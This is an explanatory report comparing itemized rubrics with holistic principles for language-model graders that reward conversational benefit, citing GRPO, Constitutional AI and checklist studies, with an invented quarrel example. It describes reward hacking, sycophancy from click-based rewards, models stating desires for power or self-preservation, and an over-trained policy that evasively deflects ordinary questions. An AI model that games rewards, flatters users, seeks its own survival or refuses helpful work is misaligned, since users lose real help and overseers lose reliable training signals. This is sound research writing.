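# Itemized rubrics and holistic principles for model grading of how much a conversation benefits the user

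## What a model grader is asked to judge, and two ways of asking

A model grader is a language model that reads another model's reply, or a whole conversation, and returns a score. Developers use graders to compare finished models and to train models. In training, the score serves as a reward, and the training procedure adjusts the model being trained, called the policy, so that high-scoring replies become more likely.

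The grader's written instructions come in two broad styles. An itemized rubric lists separate requirements, or items. The grader marks each one on its own, and the marks add up to a score. For a holistic judgment, the grader gives the whole reply a single score or preference, guided by a few principles. These are general statements of what the developer wants, which the grader has to interpret for each case. Both styles are older than language models. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) takes the distinction from educational assessment, where a teacher can give an essay one grade or mark its parts. It notes that with the most fine-grained items, the grader decides whether a reply meets a requirement rather than how fully it does.

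Graders can use either style to judge accuracy, tone or safety. This report is about judging conversational benefit, which is how much better off a conversation leaves the user in terms of their own interests, as distinct from how pleased they are at the time. Most controlled experiments that use graders' scores as rewards come from medicine, science and instruction following, so applying their results to supportive or personal conversation is usually an inference.

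### From a score to a change in the policy

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, ran a typical form of the loop on medical and scientific questions. Their policy, a seven-billion-parameter model, wrote 16 replies to each question, sampled with enough randomness to differ. A second model, GPT-4o-mini, scored all 16. The training algorithm then used the scores to update the policy, and the cycle repeated with new questions.

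They used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematics problems. GRPO takes the scores of all replies to one prompt, subtracts the group's average from each, and divides by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how widely the scores spread. The update makes every word of a reply more likely if the result is positive and less likely if it is negative. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes this as valuing a reply relative to its peers from the same prompt.

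If four replies score 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.6, the subtraction and division turn those scores into about −1.4, 0, 0 and +1.4. If the grader can hardly tell the replies apart and gives 0.50, 0.51, 0.51 and 0.52, the results are the same. A slight preference in the grader therefore changes the policy as much as a strong one, and so does noise in the second decimal place. The absolute level of the scores is also lost, so GRPO reinforces the best of four poor replies. In the basic form of the method, every word of a reply receives the same credit, so if one well-judged question earned the score, the filler around it is reinforced just as much.

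### An invented example

Later sections return to the following invented case. A user has written to a chatbot every evening for two weeks about a quarrel with her sister. In that time she has drafted the same angry message three times. Tonight she asks whether she should send it.

Reply A reads: "It makes sense that you're angry after everything you've described, and whether to send this is entirely your decision. If you do, list your main points first, write about how you feel and not about what she is like, and pick a time when she can read it in peace. A counselor could also help you work through what has been happening between you."

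Reply B reads: "You sound hurt, and tired of carrying this around. This is the third time you've drafted this message, so what do you want your sister to do once she has read it? You could leave it until morning and see whether you still want to send it."

Many readers will think B is the better reply because it draws on what the user has told the chatbot over two weeks and gives her something to think about before she does something she can't take back. But someone could argue for A, because she may have put off this message for years and need practical help to send it. In that case, B's question would delay her again.

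### Why benefit has no answer key

A program can check a reply to a mathematics problem against a reference answer. Gunjal and colleagues point out that such a check amounts to a rubric with a single item. There is no reference answer for whether the message to the sister should be sent tonight.

The closest thing to an answer about whether a conversation benefited the user would be what happens afterwards. *Position* (Anderson, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), which argues for an opt-in chatbot mode aimed at long-term well-being, lists less regret, steady progress toward goals and better relationships as the outcomes that matter in such conversations. These arrive days or weeks later and are hard to observe at scale, so developers train on immediately available signals, such as engagement or rated helpfulness.

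Measuring outcomes directly is possible but expensive. For a UK AI Security Institute trial reported in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) recruited 2,302 UK residents, had most of them talk to GPT-4o for 20 minutes about health, careers or relationships, and surveyed them again two to three weeks later. About three quarters of those who had received advice reported following it, but their well-being at follow-up was no better than that of a control group who had chatted about hobbies. Such a trial is useful for evaluating a chatbot as a whole, but it could not have supplied enough scores to train one. One training run in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), a study of rubric rewards centered on medical advice, took 300 steps, each with 64 prompts and eight replies per prompt, so 153,600 replies needed scores. Even with more money,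 measured outcomes could not provide the comparison GRPO makes between several replies to the same message, because the user in the example can live through the consequences of only one.

Asking users at the end of the conversation is much cheaper, but users can enjoy a conversation that doesn't benefit them. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. In three experiments with 2,405 participants, a single interaction with a sycophantic model, one that flatters or agrees too readily, made people less willing to take responsibility and repair a conflict. The 2025 preprint by Cheng, Lee and colleagues describes an experiment close to the sister example. About 800 people each recalled a real quarrel and discussed it over eight rounds with a chatbot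 that the researchers had made either sycophantic or not. Those with the sycophantic version were about 10% less willing to make repairs afterward, and rated its responses about 9% higher in quality. Its replies also mentioned the other person less often. This is direct evidence about personal conversation, though the researchers measured what people intended to do, not what they did. It doesn't settle the choice between replies A and B, since neither tells the user that she is in the right, but it does undermine the use of her rating as a stand-in for her interests.

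OpenAI ran into this problem with an April 2025 update that made ChatGPT sycophantic. It reported that it had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Its early assessment was that this change and several others, each of which had looked beneficial alone, may together have caused the sycophancy.

Developers therefore use graders because they have nothing better. A grader can score a hundred thousand replies, including those no user will ever see, and a developer can instruct it to look past what the user would like to hear. It may not manage to do so, and success at a related task is weak evidence that it can. Luettgau and colleagues used a grader to screen the chatbot's advice during the trial, after licensed clinicians, career coaches and counselors had supplied rubrics and example ratings. It distinguished safe advice from harmful with 96% accuracy, but a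 separate model that the researchers trained to predict the exact level on a five-point harm scale was right only 70% of the time. Based on manual review of the messages the screening grader flagged, potentially harmful advice made up 0.09% of everything the chatbot wrote. Although nearly all the advice was safe, the people who received it ended up no better off than the hobby group. OpenAI also runs graders over sensitive conversations to evaluate models before release. The main measure it describes in an addendum to its GPT-5 system card is whether the model avoided output that its policies disallow. Like the screening in the trial, this measures harm and doesn't assess whether the user benefited.

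### Proxy reward and reward hacking

A proxy reward is a score that stands in for the quality a developer wants. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies the term to the total computed from a grader's item marks, and it fits a holistic score equally well. Reward hacking occurs when training raises the proxy without raising that quality, or while lowering it. This does not require intent, because the training update reinforces whatever scored above average, regardless of why.

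*Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines a proxy as a reward that correlates with the true reward across the behavior of some starting policy. This definition explains why proxies look trustworthy before training. A developer who checks a grader against human opinion on the current model's replies is measuring that correlation. Training then moves the policy toward replies that were rare or absent in the check, where the correlation can break down.

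In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) call a proxy reward unhackable if raising its expected value can never lower the expected true reward. They prove that, across the set of all possible randomized policies, this can hold for two reward functions only if one of them is constant, meaning that it gives everything the same score. Any grading instruction that scores some replies higher than others is therefore hackable in this sense, unless the true reward is constant. But a training run visits only a small part of that set of policies, so the theorem doesn't establish how soon or how badly a particular grader will fail.

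*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* describes training a small model on medical prompts with a grader that marked each rubric item separately. The model's score on rubrics of the same kind rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on physician-written criteria held out of training fell from 54.1 to 26.0. A language model, not clinicians, did the marking in both cases. When that language model and one from another family compared answers without seeing any rubric, both preferred the untrained version in medicine but the trained version in general dialogue. The medical result is therefore a reason for caution about supportive conversation, but it does not measure performance there.

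### Three choices inside "rubric versus principles"

People who argue over rubrics and principles often have several differences in mind at once. A developer writing grading instructions chooses whether to use a list of items or a few principles, and how to combine the separate considerations into one score. A formula can combine them, which Gunjal and colleagues call explicit aggregation, or the grader can see the whole list and return one overall score, which they call implicit aggregation. The developer also chooses whether to use the same guidance for all conversations or write new guidance for each prompt.

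These choices are largely independent, as existing systems show. Gunjal and colleagues built three variants of their method (RaR) that differ in these respects. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) describes other systems that start from principles. Constitutional AI, which Anthropic published in 2022, has a model judge replies against a fixed set of principles. QA-LIGN breaks fixed principles into questions and scores the answers separately. OpenRS turns general principles into criteria suited to the pair of replies being compared.

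| Guidance | Fixed or per prompt | What combines the considerations | System |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of items | Fixed | Formula | RaR-Predefined |
| List of items | Per prompt | Formula | RaR-Explicit |
| List of items | Per prompt | Grader | RaR-Implicit |
| Principles | Fixed | Grader | Constitutional AI |
| Principles, split into questions | Fixed | Formula | QA-LIGN |
| Principles, turned into criteria | Per prompt | Formula | OpenRS |

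The table leaves out two combinations in which the grader does its own weighing, one with a fixed list and one with principles written for each prompt. The training loop allows both. Items and principles are also not sharply distinct, since both systems in the bottom two rows start with principles and end with something close to a checklist.

Shan and Shao propose treating constitutions (documents made up of principles) and rubrics as the same object, except that constitutions are general and rubrics are adapted to a particular input. This describes the difference between fixed and per-prompt guidance well. It describes RaR-Predefined less well, because that guidance is fixed but consists of separate items, such as whether the response is concise.

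Gunjal and colleagues report that their best variant, RaR-Implicit, beat a grader without a rubric by up to 31% in relative terms on HealthBench, a benchmark of clinical conversations. Both graders gave one overall rating from 1 to 10, but only RaR-Implicit's had a list of items to consult, so the result is evidence for giving the grader a list, not for scoring items separately. The comparison doesn't test scoring formulas, and it isn't evidence against principles, because the grader without a rubric had no principles either. RaR-Predefined did worse than the variants with prompt-specific lists, which Gunjal and colleagues attribute to generic items that miss what a given prompt requires. That explanation is plausible, but RaR-Predefined also gave every item equal weight, so it differs from RaR-Explicit in two ways.

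For the user with the angry message, the choice between fixed and per-prompt guidance may matter as much as the choice between items and principles. A fixed list can include an item about acknowledging the user's feelings, which replies A and B both do, but not one about noticing the three drafts, because its author didn't know about them. A rubric written for this conversation could include that item if its author, human or model, had first read two weeks of messages and seen that the drafts mattered. A fixed principle about helping people act in ways they will later endorse doesn't mention the drafts either, so the grader has to notice them.

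## How an itemized rubric becomes a reward

Turning a rubric into a reward takes four steps. Someone writes the items, gives each one a weight, has the grader mark every item for every reply, and applies a formula that combines the marks into one number. A small decision at any step can change which of two replies training reinforces.

### Writing and weighting the items

Prompt-specific rubrics have to cover thousands of prompts, so a language model often writes them. In *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues (2025) compared two ways for a model to write the items. In the direct method, a model lists the requirements in the user's instruction. In the candidate-based method, four smaller models first write answers of varying quality, then a larger model lists the ways a reply could fail and gives each item an importance weight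 from 0 to 100.

When the researchers compared lists for 50 instructions by hand, they preferred the candidate-based list 56% of the time and the direct one 38%. The clearest difference was that items in the candidate-based lists more often tested only one thing. Candidate-based lists also worked better for training. On FollowBench, which tests instructions with several constraints, a policy trained on them satisfied every constraint in 75.3% of cases, compared with 72.8% for a policy trained on direct lists.

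This may matter more in personal conversation than in the tasks they tested. Nothing in the question about the angry message would prompt a model to write an item about the three drafts, but a model that also reads several attempted replies, one of which mentions the drafts, can at least compare that reply with the others.

The weights have less support. The larger model assigns them based on its own estimate of each item's importance, and no step in the method tests whether an item with a weight of 90 matters more to users than one with a weight of 75.

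### Marking them

The simplest mark is yes or no. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (Yazdani, Souri and colleagues, 2026) uses this kind of mark in training. The grader is given the prompt, one reply and one item, but not the item weights, and it answers in one word whether what the item describes is present. If the item describes a mistake, the training code reverses the answer, so that a reply earns the mark by avoiding the mistake.

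Grading each rubric item separately multiplies the number of requests to the grader. One training step with 32 medical prompts and eight replies to each took about 7,700 requests, which works out to roughly 30 rubric items per prompt. Grading took longer than any other timed stage of the step.

Viswanathan and colleagues used graded marks instead. Their grader scored each item from 0 to 100, and they averaged 25 such scores to reduce noise. Where code could check an item, such as whether a certain word appears, they averaged the grader's score with the program's result. Unlike yes-or-no marks, graded marks preserve the difference between a perfunctory "you sound hurt" and a sentence that shows the chatbot has followed the quarrel. They also take a lot of computation, and scoring pairs of replies to 130,000 instructions took about four days on eight high-end processors.

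### Adding up the marks

The usual formula for explicit aggregation is:

reward = (weights of the positive items met + absolute weights of the negative items avoided) ÷ (sum of the absolute weights of all items)

The result lies between 0 and 1. For the quarrel with the sister, suppose the rubric has five weighted items: the reply acknowledges the user's feelings (2), respects her choice (2), offers a concrete step (3), mentions outside support (2), and endorses an unfounded claim about the sister (−3). The absolute values of the weights sum to 12.

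The policy has written four replies, including A and B from the previous section. Reply C adds one sentence to B: "A counselor could also help you think this through." Reply D is a single sentence: "Wait until morning before you send anything." The table shows the points each reply earns. The last row gives each reply's advantage, the standardized score that GRPO computes.

| Item | Weight | A | B | C | D |
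|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acknowledges feelings | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Respects her choice | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Offers a concrete step | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Mentions outside support | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Endorses an unfounded claim | −3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| **Total out of 12** | | 12 | 8 | 10 | 6 |
| **Advantage** | | +1.34 | −0.45 | +0.45 | −1.34 |

Reply A gets full marks. Reply B, which many readers will have preferred, scores below the group's average, so the update makes it less likely. Reply C is B with one added sentence, which raises the score above the average, so C becomes more likely.

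Training on this pair mainly teaches the policy to add the sentence about a counselor. C opens with B's exact words, so the decrease in their probability from B and the increase from C nearly cancel. The added sentence might help the user, or it might be boilerplate that she skips. The reward is the same either way, because the item only requires a reply to mention outside support.

B's score also depends on a strict reading of one item. B never says that the decision is hers, so the grader in the table withholds the two points for respecting her choice. But B asks what she wants and leaves the matter open, and another grader could reasonably count that as respect. B would then score 10 and C 12, and the advantages would become +0.82 for A and C, 0 for B and −1.63 for D. Rewording the item as "tells the user that the decision is hers" would remove the ambiguity, but it would also reward a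 stock phrase.

The heaviest penalty in the rubric has no effect on this group. All four replies avoid the unfounded claim, so each gets three points for it, and subtracting the group average cancels those points. Such ties are common in practice. Yazdani and colleagues found that 52% to 81% of items, depending on the policy and the data, received the same mark for every reply in a group. With a points formula, these items give the policy no direction at that step, whatever their weight.

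A developer could also subtract the penalty when a reply makes the mistake, and divide by the sum of the positive weights alone. The four replies would then score 9/9, 5/9, 7/9 and 3/9. For a single prompt, this only shifts and rescales the rewards, so the advantages stay the same, but the published scores change. An empty reply earns 3/12 under the formula above because it endorses nothing, and zero under the alternative. An average rubric score of 70% is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how many of the points were for avoiding mistakes.

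### What training on checklists achieved

Viswanathan and colleagues call their method reinforcement learning from checklist feedback. They took their 130,000 instructions from WildChat, a collection of real conversations between people and chatbots, and left out conversations longer than two turns. The policy, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, wrote two replies to each instruction, and the researchers used a weighted average of the item scores only to decide which was better. They kept the 40% of pairs that differed most on at least one item and trained the policy on them with direct preference optimization rather than GRPO. Direct preference optimization makes the preferred reply in each pair more likely relative to the rejected one.

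They then repeated the procedure with other ways of picking the winner. Two used reward models, which are trained to predict which reply people would prefer. Another used the same grader with a nearly identical prompt and the same 25 samples, but asked for one overall score without a checklist.

| What picked the better reply | InFoBench | FollowBench, all constraints met | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval |
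|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 78.1 | 71.4 | 51.3 | 33.5 |
| Checklist | 84.1 | 75.3 | 54.6 | 36.2 |
| Same grader, no checklist | 76.1 | 70.3 | 51.0 | 28.8 |
| Skywork reward model | 82.0 | 69.5 | 55.1 | 44.8 |
| ArmoRM reward model | 83.5 | 70.4 | 50.8 | 37.6 |

InFoBench and FollowBench measure how many explicit constraints a reply satisfies, IFEval tests format constraints, and Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval report win rates on more general requests. Checklist feedback was the only method that improved the policy on all five benchmarks. The gains were about six points on InFoBench, four on FollowBench and three on Arena-Hard.

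The row without a checklist is the most informative for comparing rubrics with overall judgments, because it used the same grader. Training on its overall scores made the policy slightly worse on all four benchmarks in the table. In one example that suggests why, the grader scored two translations of a greeting into Spanish and gave 100 to both a correct translation and a garbled string of several languages. With a checklist, it gave the garbled one 0. But in the checklist version the grader had a list to consult and also scored each item separately, so the result doesn't show which change helped. The overall grader also had no principles to work from, as in the comparison by Gunjal and colleagues.

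The benchmarks somewhat favor checklists, since two of them are themselves lists of constraints. On AlpacaEval, training with the Skywork reward model raised the score by 11 points, while training with the checklist raised it by fewer than three. The checklist scores were also worse than both reward models at predicting which of two replies people had preferred, particularly on safety, where they were right 71% of the time and the reward models more than 90%. The researchers warn that the method doesn't replace safety training. That warning would matter if the method were used for emotional conversations, where some users are in danger.

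The first training runs also suggested that the checklists were incomplete, because the policy sometimes produced a high-level overview of a reply instead of the reply itself. The researchers then added one item, with the maximum weight, to every checklist. It covers whether the reply addresses the request directly, without excess material, and in a tone that suits the context, so it works much like a holistic principle.

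### Rubrics for supportive conversation

None of those benchmarks involves someone in distress, but Yuan, Cui and colleagues (2025) trained a model for emotional support in *Kardia-R1*. They had GPT-4o simulate both sides of 22,080 conversations, giving the simulated users profiles adapted from 671 members of an online personality forum. They first trained the policy to imitate the easier conversations, then used GRPO on the harder ones, with eight candidate replies at each point.

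A grader, Qwen3-8B, scored each reply on five fixed criteria:

- relevance to what the user wants and needs emotionally
- fluency and clarity
- empathy
- consistency with the expected persona, including tone and voice
- safety

The combined rubric score made up one third of the reward. Another third depended on naming the user's emotion correctly, and the rest on putting the output in the required format. If the rubric's five criteria counted equally, empathy made up one fifteenth of the reward, a fifth as much as correct formatting.

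Yuan and colleagues report that their trained models scored higher on empathy than the untrained ones, but most of the gain came from imitation. On the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the empathy score was 2.59 before training, 3.74 after imitation and 3.79 after reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning improved persona consistency more, from 4.39 to 4.64. When the researchers replaced the rubric with a reward for resembling reference replies, the scores were 3.74 for empathy and 4.42 for persona consistency, so the rubric seems to have helped. On the smallest model, though, relevance and safety were slightly lower after reinforcement learning than after imitation alone.

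GPT-5-mini gave these scores, using the same five criteria that the training rewarded. Three psychology experts separately compared replies from 160 test cases and tended to prefer the trained model to GPT-4o and to PsyLLM, a model built for counseling. They did not compare it with the version trained by imitation alone, so we can't tell from their preferences what the rubric contributed. Because the users were simulated, the evaluation also couldn't measure whether the conversations benefited real people.

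A different list appears in Madani and Srihari (2025), in *ESC-Judge*, which they built to evaluate support chatbots and not to train them. Its nine dimensions come from a counseling textbook by Clara Hill, who divides a helping conversation into exploration, insight and action:

| Stage | What the grader compares |
|---|---|
| Exploration | Empathic understanding; encouraging emotional expression; exploring thoughts and stories |
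| Insight | Building trust first; assessing readiness for insight; challenging and interpreting gently |
| Action | Clarifying the change the user wants; checking readiness and collaborating; generating and weighing options |

GPT-4o generated candidate dimensions from the text of the book, and the researchers vetted them, dropping or rewording any on which annotators disagreed too much in a pilot. The grader, o1-mini, reads two whole conversations with the same simulated person and picks the better one on a single dimension or records a tie. It judges each pair twice, with the order swapped the second time, and a changed verdict counts as a tie. Wins count 1, ties ½ and losses 0, and each stage's result is an average over three dimensions. Madani and Srihari keep the three stages' results separate so that a chatbot can't make up for poor listening with good advice. Using the results as a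 GRPO reward would require merging them.

The example replies would probably rank differently under this list. Hill's approach calls for settling what the person wants to change before planning any action. B does that when it asks what the user wants her sister to do, while A goes straight to advice on writing the message. In a sample comparison from the paper, the grader preferred a chatbot that kept asking about the person's feelings to one that listed tips, at least on exploration. The bias toward advice that put A ahead of B came from the five items, not the formula.

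In ESC-Judge, two PhD-level annotators rated 100 pairs of conversations, and the grader agreed with them in 83% to 86% of cases, depending on the stage. These headline percentages come from only 27 to 29 cases per stage, after averaging the dimensions and discarding ties. On the larger sets of verdicts before averaging, agreement was 88% for exploration but 73% for insight and 74% for action.

Agreement also varied widely between dimensions. The grader matched the annotators in 91% of decisions on empathic understanding but only 58% on readiness for insight, where guessing would give 50%. Readiness determines whether B's question is well timed or intrusive. These results suggest that a grader can recognize an empathic tone much more reliably than a person's readiness to be challenged.

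In another test, chatbots whose prompts contained Hill's guidelines did better at every stage than the same chatbots without them. This confirms that the grader detects whether a chatbot follows Hill, but not that following Hill helps people, because the guidelines and the grading dimensions come from the same source.

### What adding up assumes

Adding points lets strength on some items compensate for failure on others. Suppose another reply does everything A does but also tells the user that her sister has always envied her, which nothing in the conversation supports. It loses three points and scores 9/12, ahead of B's 8. A developer who disagrees with that ranking can raise the penalty. If the penalty is more than four points, B scores higher, and if it is more than six, even the curt reply D does. The developer can also give a total of zero to any reply that endorses such a claim. Viswanathan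 and colleagues define a checklist in a similar all-or-nothing way, where a reply is acceptable only if it meets every requirement. Their reward is nonetheless a weighted average, presumably because a model learns very little from a reward that is nearly always zero.

Adding up the points also hides which rubric items a reply met. A brisk reply that says only "It's your decision, but you could wait until morning" gets two points for respecting her choice, three for the step and three for avoiding the claim. Its total is 8, the same as B's, so GRPO treats the two replies as equally good.

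Yazdani and colleagues replace the sum with a method from educational testing. Item response theory treats the answers to an exam as evidence about a student's ability, and takes into account that some questions are harder than others and some are more revealing. They treat rubric items in the same way, as evidence about one underlying quality of the reply. The probability that a reply of quality z meets an item is

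P = Φ(a × (z − b))

where Φ is the cumulative normal curve, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1. The difficulty b is the quality at which a reply has an even chance of meeting the item. The discrimination a says how steeply the chance rises around that point. Given a reply's marks, the method finds the value of z that best explains the whole pattern, starting from the assumption that most replies are near zero. That value is the reward. A small network predicts a and b from the text of the prompt and the item, and learns from new marks as the policy changes.

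Suppose two items have equal points and equal discrimination, but one has difficulty 0 and the other has difficulty 2. A reply that meets only the easy item gets an estimated quality of about 0.4, and a reply that meets only the hard one gets about 0.6. The points formula would give both replies the same score. Surprising failures also count heavily. If a reply had a 90% chance of meeting an item, missing it moves the estimate nine times as much as meeting it would. A reply that endorses the claim about the sister could therefore lose a lot when almost all other replies avoid it.

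This reward does not use the developer's own weights. An item's difficulty reflects how often replies meet it rather than how much it benefits the user. If chatbots nearly always acknowledge feelings but seldom say that the decision is the user's, the brisk reply may well score above B because it met the item that replies rarely meet.

The method also assumes that better replies are more likely to meet each item. This is reasonable when the items are facts that a medical answer should contain, but doubtful for an item like "offers a concrete step", since the best reply to someone who needs to be heard may offer none. Yazdani and colleagues restrict their claims to rubrics whose items all reflect a single target, and suggest that rubrics with explicit trade-offs might need several targets.

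Three small models were trained on medical and scientific rubrics and on RubricBench, a set with human-written items in five domains. With Qwen3.5-4B, the policy trained on the new reward met 75.1% of items on average, 1.7 percentage points more than the policy trained on the points formula. With the other two models, the methods performed about equally, at 59.2% against 59.4% and 53.8% against 53.7%. Each condition had only one training run, so the 1.7-point difference could be partly luck.

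Neither reward improved results much on a benchmark outside its training data. Before training, the Qwen3.5-4B policy met 58.8% of items on HealthBench's 5,000 prompts. After medical training, it met 59.8% with the points formula and 60.9% with the item-response reward. On held-out prompts from the medical training set, the policy had gained 3.6 points with the points formula.

The difference in length was larger and more consistent. Typical replies were 10.6% to 47.9% shorter with the item-response reward, depending on the model, and they were shorter on every data set. On the smallest model, training with the points formula more than doubled the length of a typical reply, while training with the item-response reward added about a fifth. The researchers don't establish the cause, but a plausible one is that each added sentence is a chance to collect another item's points, as it was for reply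 C. The shorter replies met about as many items or slightly more, so the extra length added very little even by the rubric's own measure. Only a language model marked the replies, so it is unknown whether people would find the shorter ones more helpful.

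## How a holistic judgment guided by principles becomes a reward

Under the itemized rubric, reply C beat reply B because its extra sentence about a counselor earned two points. A holistic grader assigns no fixed points to that sentence and may give it a lot of weight or none. Training still requires a number, which developers usually get in one of three ways.

The simplest method is to ask the grader for a rating, often from 1 to 10, and use it as the reward. Suppose the grader gives A a 7, B and C an 8, and D a 5. GRPO turns these ratings into advantages of 0 for A, +0.82 for B and C, and −1.63 for D. B now becomes more likely, and C gains nothing from its extra sentence. But the scale is coarse, and if all four replies get a 7, the policy learns nothing from the prompt.

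A grader can also compare two replies and pick the one that fits the principle better, so it doesn't need a consistent idea of what a score of 7 means. However, comparing every pair of the 16 replies that Gunjal and colleagues sampled per question would take 120 comparisons instead of 16 ratings.

The third way uses many such choices to train a separate preference model, which reads a single reply and returns a score. Training adjusts the scores until the gaps between them predict the choices, usually with this formula:

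P(first reply preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(s₁ − s₂)))

Here s₁ and s₂ are the two replies' scores. Equal scores predict an even split, a gap of 1 predicts that the first reply wins 73% of the time, and a gap of 2 predicts 88%. The preference model can then score every reply the policy writes. The principle affects those scores only through the choices the model was trained on, so a developer who rewords the principle has to collect new choices and retrain the model.

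### Constitutional AI

*Constitutional AI*, by Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic (2022), introduced the method that made written principles a common source of rewards. An earlier Anthropic assistant had learned to answer sensitive questions with phrases like "I can't answer that" because the people rating it had rewarded evasion. The new method was meant to train a harmless assistant that would explain its objections, and to do so without any human labels for harm.

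The method had two stages. In the first, the researchers took a model trained only to be helpful and gave it prompts meant to provoke harmful replies. When asked how to get into a neighbor's wifi, the model named an app that would do it. The researchers then asked the model to identify what was harmful in its reply, and then to rewrite the reply to fix those problems. In the new version, the model called hacking an invasion of privacy and advised against it. The researchers ran four rounds of critique and revision on each of about 183,000 prompts, choosing one of 16 principles at random for each round. They then trained a fresh model to imitate the revisions, along with ordinary helpful replies.

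In the second stage, this model wrote two replies to each provoking prompt. Another model, the feedback model, received the conversation, the replies as options (A) and (B), and one principle from a second set of 16. One of these principles is to choose the reply that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say". The preference model was then trained to predict the probability that the feedback model assigned to each letter. If the feedback model put 70% on (A), the target was 70%, which corresponds to scoring (A) about 0.85 higher than (B).

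The researchers also tried letting the feedback model reason in writing before it answered. On 438 test comparisons, this made larger models noticeably more accurate. It also made them overconfident, because the reasoning usually settled on one option and pushed the probability close to 0 or 100%. Matching a 99% label requires a gap of 4.6 between the two replies' scores. They therefore limited the labels to between 40% and 60%, which keeps the target gap below about 0.4. Without that limit, the policy learned to give more extreme replies.

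The preference model was trained on 182,831 choices about harm made by the feedback model and 135,296 choices about helpfulness made by humans. Crowdworkers judged the policy trained on its scores to be less harmful, at a given level of helpfulness, than one trained on human labels for both qualities. The comparison somewhat favored the new policy, because crowdworkers had been told to prefer an explained objection to an evasive reply when both were harmless. Too much training made the new policy harsh or prone to stock reassurance, a kind of exploit covered in a later section.

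The principles in Constitutional AI dealt only with harm, and people still decided which replies were helpful. The experiment therefore gave evidence that a grader can apply broad principles about harm, but didn't test whether it can apply a principle about a user's interests.

### One broad principle against many specific ones

Bai and colleagues found that the number of principles made no significant difference to how harmless the revised replies were. In *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI*, Kundu, Bai and colleagues (2023) tested whether one principle, roughly "do what's best for humanity", could replace a detailed constitution. They looked at five traits that chatbots sometimes express: desire for power, self-preservation and self-replication, a taste for risk, and insistence on having their own identity.

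The detailed constitution had four principles for each trait. The broad one consisted of nine questions, such as which reply "someone who deeply loves humanity" would prefer, and the researchers drew one at random for each comparison. Three of the nine mention the AI's own interests or desires, so the broad constitution contained a hint about the traits being tested.

A model with 175 billion parameters chose between pairs of replies using either the detailed or the broad constitution, and preference models of the same size learned from its choices. One broad preference model learned from the same questions and replies as the detailed one, so only the principles differed. Another broad model learned from 97,706 questions about a wider range of traits.

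The main test used nine sets of about 1,000 questions, with each question pairing a harmless answer with a risky one. The researchers measured how often a preference model scored the harmless answer higher. Models based on broad principles nearly matched the one based on detailed principles on some traits and did slightly worse on average. They were weakest on insistence on an identity, where they scored the harmless answer higher nearly 60% of the time, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. Kundu and colleagues suggest that this trait is less obviously connected to the good of humanity. Detailed principles gave better control here because they named a problem that the grader might not have found by itself. The broad principles worked well on these traits only at 175 billion parameters, where the models did much better than at 52 billion.

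The broad preference model trained on the wider questions did surprisingly well on ordinary harm. On 500 pairs of replies for which four crowdworkers agreed on the less harmful one, it picked the less harmful reply more often than a model trained on human labels for helpfulness and harm.

Kundu and colleagues then trained three policies from the same starting model, on the same prompts, for 500 steps each.

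| Principles behind the reward | Choices by the feedback model | Human choices about helpfulness | Resulting policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good of humanity | 97,706 | None | As harmless as the third policy after 250 steps, then increasingly evasive and unhelpful |
| Good of humanity | 97,706 | 97,706 | As helpful as the third policy and nearly as harmless |
| The 2022 principles about harm | 97,706 | 97,706 | More inclined than the other two to state a desire for power or survival |

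The policy trained without helpfulness data shows what a broad principle can leave out. When asked how it would protect something essential to its survival, it declined to give advice and recommended "trusted human experts". This policy scored as the most harmless of the three on an automatic measure of harm, since deflecting a question harms nobody, but crowdworkers marked it down for evasiveness. Given the question about the message to the sister, such a policy might well only refer the user to a counselor. A principle about the good of humanity gives a grader little reason to penalize a reply that fails to help one user.

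The lower rate of stated desires for power in the first two rows is harder to interpret, because the choice of training questions may explain part of the difference. The preference models in those rows were trained on questions about such traits, while the one in the third row was trained on prompts that provoke ordinary harm.

Kundu and colleagues write that their approach leaves the AI to interpret what is good for humanity, which they consider a potentially huge problem. They expect the interpretation to depend on the training data and vary by language and era. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), which compares AI constitutions with political ones, describes this as a tradeoff in which a general principle covers more cases but becomes vague and unpredictable in use.

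Kyrychenko, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *C3AI*, later tested individual principles against human choices. They took 1,800 conversations in which people had already chosen between two replies, and had a small model, Llama-3-8B, choose again under each of 185 principles. On average, its choices matched the human ones 57.8% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. On conversations about helpfulness, the best principles were among the least specific. "Choose the response that provides the better answer" reached 68.5% and asking for the more helpful response reached 66.8%, while the average for all principles was 58.6%. Perhaps a vague instruction lets the grader use whatever general sense of a good reply it already has. Even if that sense resembles what people choose, their choices may not benefit them.

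Kyrychenko and colleagues also trained a policy on 58 principles from Anthropic's constitution and had a grader compare its replies with the original model's. The trained policy won 63% of comparisons on avoiding aggression and 62% on caution with medical advice, but only 25% on putting humanity first and 26% on friendliness. The researchers suggest that models follow concrete prohibitions more easily than abstract ideals. But all the training conversations came from a collection about harmful requests, where caution is often right, and a small model did the grading. The experiment doesn't establish that the pattern holds with larger graders. Like the experiments by Bai and colleagues and by Kundu and colleagues, it didn't examine supportive conversation.

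### How a grader fills in a broad principle

A developer who wants conversations to benefit the user might write this principle: "Prefer the reply that better serves the user's long-term interests, as she would see them on reflection. Don't favor a reply because she will enjoy reading it in the moment."

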